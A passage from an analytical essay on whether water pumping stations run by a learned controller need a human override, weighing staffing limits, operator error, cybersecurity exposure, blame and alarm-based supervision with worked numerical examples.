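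Manual operation takes more staff at a time when several sites need attention. CCX Media reports that Plymouth's public works director described the response there as "all hands on deck". In Dark Reading's *Kansas Water Plant Pivots to Analog After Cyber Event*, the security consultant Shawn Waldman calls manual mode a last resort because it strains employees. Arkansas City, the town in that article, ran its treatment plant fully by hand after an incident in September 2024 and reported no disruption. But in a breach that Waldman's firm investigated, the team isolated the operator screens and let the plant run as normal.

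The shortage matters most if one fault stops many stations. Suppose the pumps stop at ten stations like the example, each with a half-full tank and average demand, and remote control is unavailable. One on-call worker restarts the first station after 100 minutes and another every 75 minutes after that. A tank runs dry 278 minutes after its pumps stop, and by then the worker has restarted three stations. Customers of the other seven lose water, even though every station has a working override.

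Such a fault is plausible. The FBI and EPA warn that when outside suppliers set up their customers' networks in similar ways, attackers who succeed against one customer may be able to repeat the attack on others.

The best reply is to make the override require as little labour as possible. It should normally put the station under the level rule, which needs no further attention if its sensor works, and leave hand control for when the rule fails. Because an attack can disable the PLC that runs the level rule, a utility with many stations could also wire two float switches to the drives, one to start the pumps at 4 m and one to stop them at 7 m. If only the PLCs had failed, these switches would keep all ten tanks in the example supplied that night without anyone visiting the stations.

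The objection holds for a utility with two employees and no such fallback, because the utility can't claim to have an override at ten stations if it can reach only three of them in time.

### People make mistakes too

An unreported manual switch-off contributed to Richmond's second flood, and the routine pump test that LeChevallier and colleagues describe caused negative pressure several miles away. Neither event involved a learned controller, but both show why overriding one is itself risky.

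The size of that risk depends on how often people take over. Suppose the override at the example station would stop nine out of ten of the controller's dangerous errors, so it prevents 0.45 a year. If operators take over twice a month, that is 24 chances a year to make a mistake:

break-even risk per takeover = 0.45 ÷ 24 = 1.9%

The override does more harm than it prevents if more than about one takeover in 53 causes a dangerous event. With only four takeovers a year, that threshold would be about one in nine. An operator who constantly corrects harmless choices by the software can therefore make the override do more harm than good.

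The utility can lower the risk by keeping the slow ramps, minimum speeds and motor protection active in manual mode, giving operators clear criteria for taking over, and fixing the causes of repeated interventions. These measures keep the override available for the rare cases that justify it. They would not have prevented the communication failure at Richmond. Preventing that would have taken a rule that nobody switches off a pump without telling the control room.

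### The override as a way in

A command that lets an operator stop the controller from home could also let an attacker stop it. Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told WABE that he and his colleagues had found more than 7,000 PLCs open to the internet, mostly for convenience. After they warned the owners, 30% took the devices offline. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that attackers targeted one controller model in July and that 791 units were still accessible in mid-November.

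Some operators refuse remote access. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told NPR that he had kept it out of his system because it would cost too much to keep secure.

A switch on the motor starter has no network connection to attack, but someone has to drive to it. At the example station, restoring the pumps this way takes 100 minutes instead of 20, which is acceptable if the tank holds at least 3.4 m of water. The switch is a poor choice for a zone that would lose pressure long before the on-call worker arrived.

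A utility can also limit what the remote override does. If the remote command can only select the level rule, an attacker who gains control of it can make the station pump when electricity is expensive but cannot use it to empty the tank. Stopping the pumps is more dangerous, so the utility can require someone on site to give that command or install an interlock that blocks it when the tank is low. The connection still needs a secure gateway, because an intruder may be able to use it to reach other equipment.

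### Blame without control

An override can also protect the utility's reputation at the expense of its staff. Suppose the pumps fail at 02:00 in the direct-pumped version of the example station and an alarm goes off at once. The pressure vessel empties in about four minutes, but the on-call worker needs 90 minutes to wake up, travel, find the fault and restart the pumps. The log will show an alarm at 02:00 and no working pump until 03:30. A manager reading it the next morning may think the worker responded slowly, although nobody could have arrived and restarted the pumps before the vessel emptied.

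Critics of oversight mandates argue that a law or policy requiring a human overseer can make an unsafe system look acceptable and relieve its designers of the pressure to fix it. In their view, the overseer then serves mainly as someone to blame when the system fails.

This is a serious objection to counting an override as a safeguard without checking that it works. A utility can meet it by approving the automatic protection on the assumption that nobody will respond, and then adding the override as an extra. It can hold operators responsible only when they had more time than the response time measured in drills. If they had less, whoever approved the arrangement is responsible. Removing the override would not help the worker in the example, who would still get the call and would have even less power to act on it.

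### Who supports what

Security agencies want manual control mainly because digital systems can fail or fall under someone else's control. In an article quoted by ASIS, the former CISA director Jen Easterly asks Congress for at least $3 billion in new cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, including money for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regular exercises at water facilities. The nine-agency guidance on AI also calls for a way to return to conventional or manual control.

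Some vendors keep the override for commercial reasons as well as safety. RLCore, for example, lets operators switch to manual control at any time. This makes its product easier to sell to a cautious utility, and it means operators can take over during events the software cannot predict.

Supporters of autonomous operation can point to the Netherlands, where predictive control and unmanned systems have run for years. This is good evidence that operators do not need to watch stations constantly, but weaker evidence for removing the override, because the plants in the Dutch trial kept level control as a back-up.

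People disagree more sharply about whether the law should require an override. Montana's legislature considered such a requirement but removed it before passing its 2025 act. A person can consistently think that the example station needs an override and that a statewide mandate would produce many useless ones.

### Three proposals compared

People who argue for "a human in the loop" may mean any of three arrangements. Under constant watching, someone follows the station's screen at all times. Under supervision by alarm, nobody watches routinely, but the equipment alerts a worker when it detects a problem. With only an override, staff can take over but have to learn of the problem some other way, such as from a customer's call or during a scheduled visit.

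| Arrangement | Tank-fed example station | Direct-pumped zone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | Pumps restart in about 20 minutes, before even a 20% full tank empties at peak demand | Too slow for the first 50 seconds, but quick to correct the automatic response |
| Supervision by alarm | Pumps restart in about 100 minutes, soon enough if the tank holds at least 3.4 m | Too slow to prevent the loss of pressure, but staff learn of it |
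| Override without routine watching | The tank may empty before anyone notices | Customers lose pressure before anyone acts |

Constant monitoring is expensive. Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs $438,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Split across forty stations, that is about $11,000 each, still more than the learned controller is likely to save at the example station. The operator on duty would also have an average of only 90 seconds an hour for each station. A utility that already has a control room can avoid much of the extra cost, but its operators would still have to divide their attention among the stations.

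An override does not protect the example station well enough if nobody has a reason to use it. If staff visit once a day, the next visit comes an average of 12 hours after a fault, but a full tank lasts only 9.3 hours at average demand.

Supervision by alarm suits the tank best, provided the alarm works. In July 2026, Maple Plain lost water pressure because the radio link between its water tower and treatment facility failed while the communication-failure alarms were disabled, according to the City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). Staff could cope with a loss of automatic control once they knew about it. When the cyberattack came 16 days later, they noticed it early in the morning and kept the water running.

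An alarm system has to alert staff when a station stops communicating, as well as when it reports a fault. It should also have a second way to reach them. The Columbia Basin Herald (2026) reports that Ephrata, Washington, began working to have its SCADA system notify staff in at least two ways after a pipe break led to boil-water advisories. If each route fails 1 time in 20 and the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 400. But if both routes depend on the same radio, the second is almost no help when that radio fails.

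In a direct-pumped zone, none of the three arrangements can replace automatic protection, but they matter after it has acted. Suppose a duty pump fails and the standby takes over within 25 seconds. Customers may notice nothing, but the station no longer has a spare. If each of the two running pumps fails at random about once a year (an invented rate), the chance of losing another is about 0.5% when an alarm leads to a repair within a day, and about 3.8% when nobody finds out for a week.
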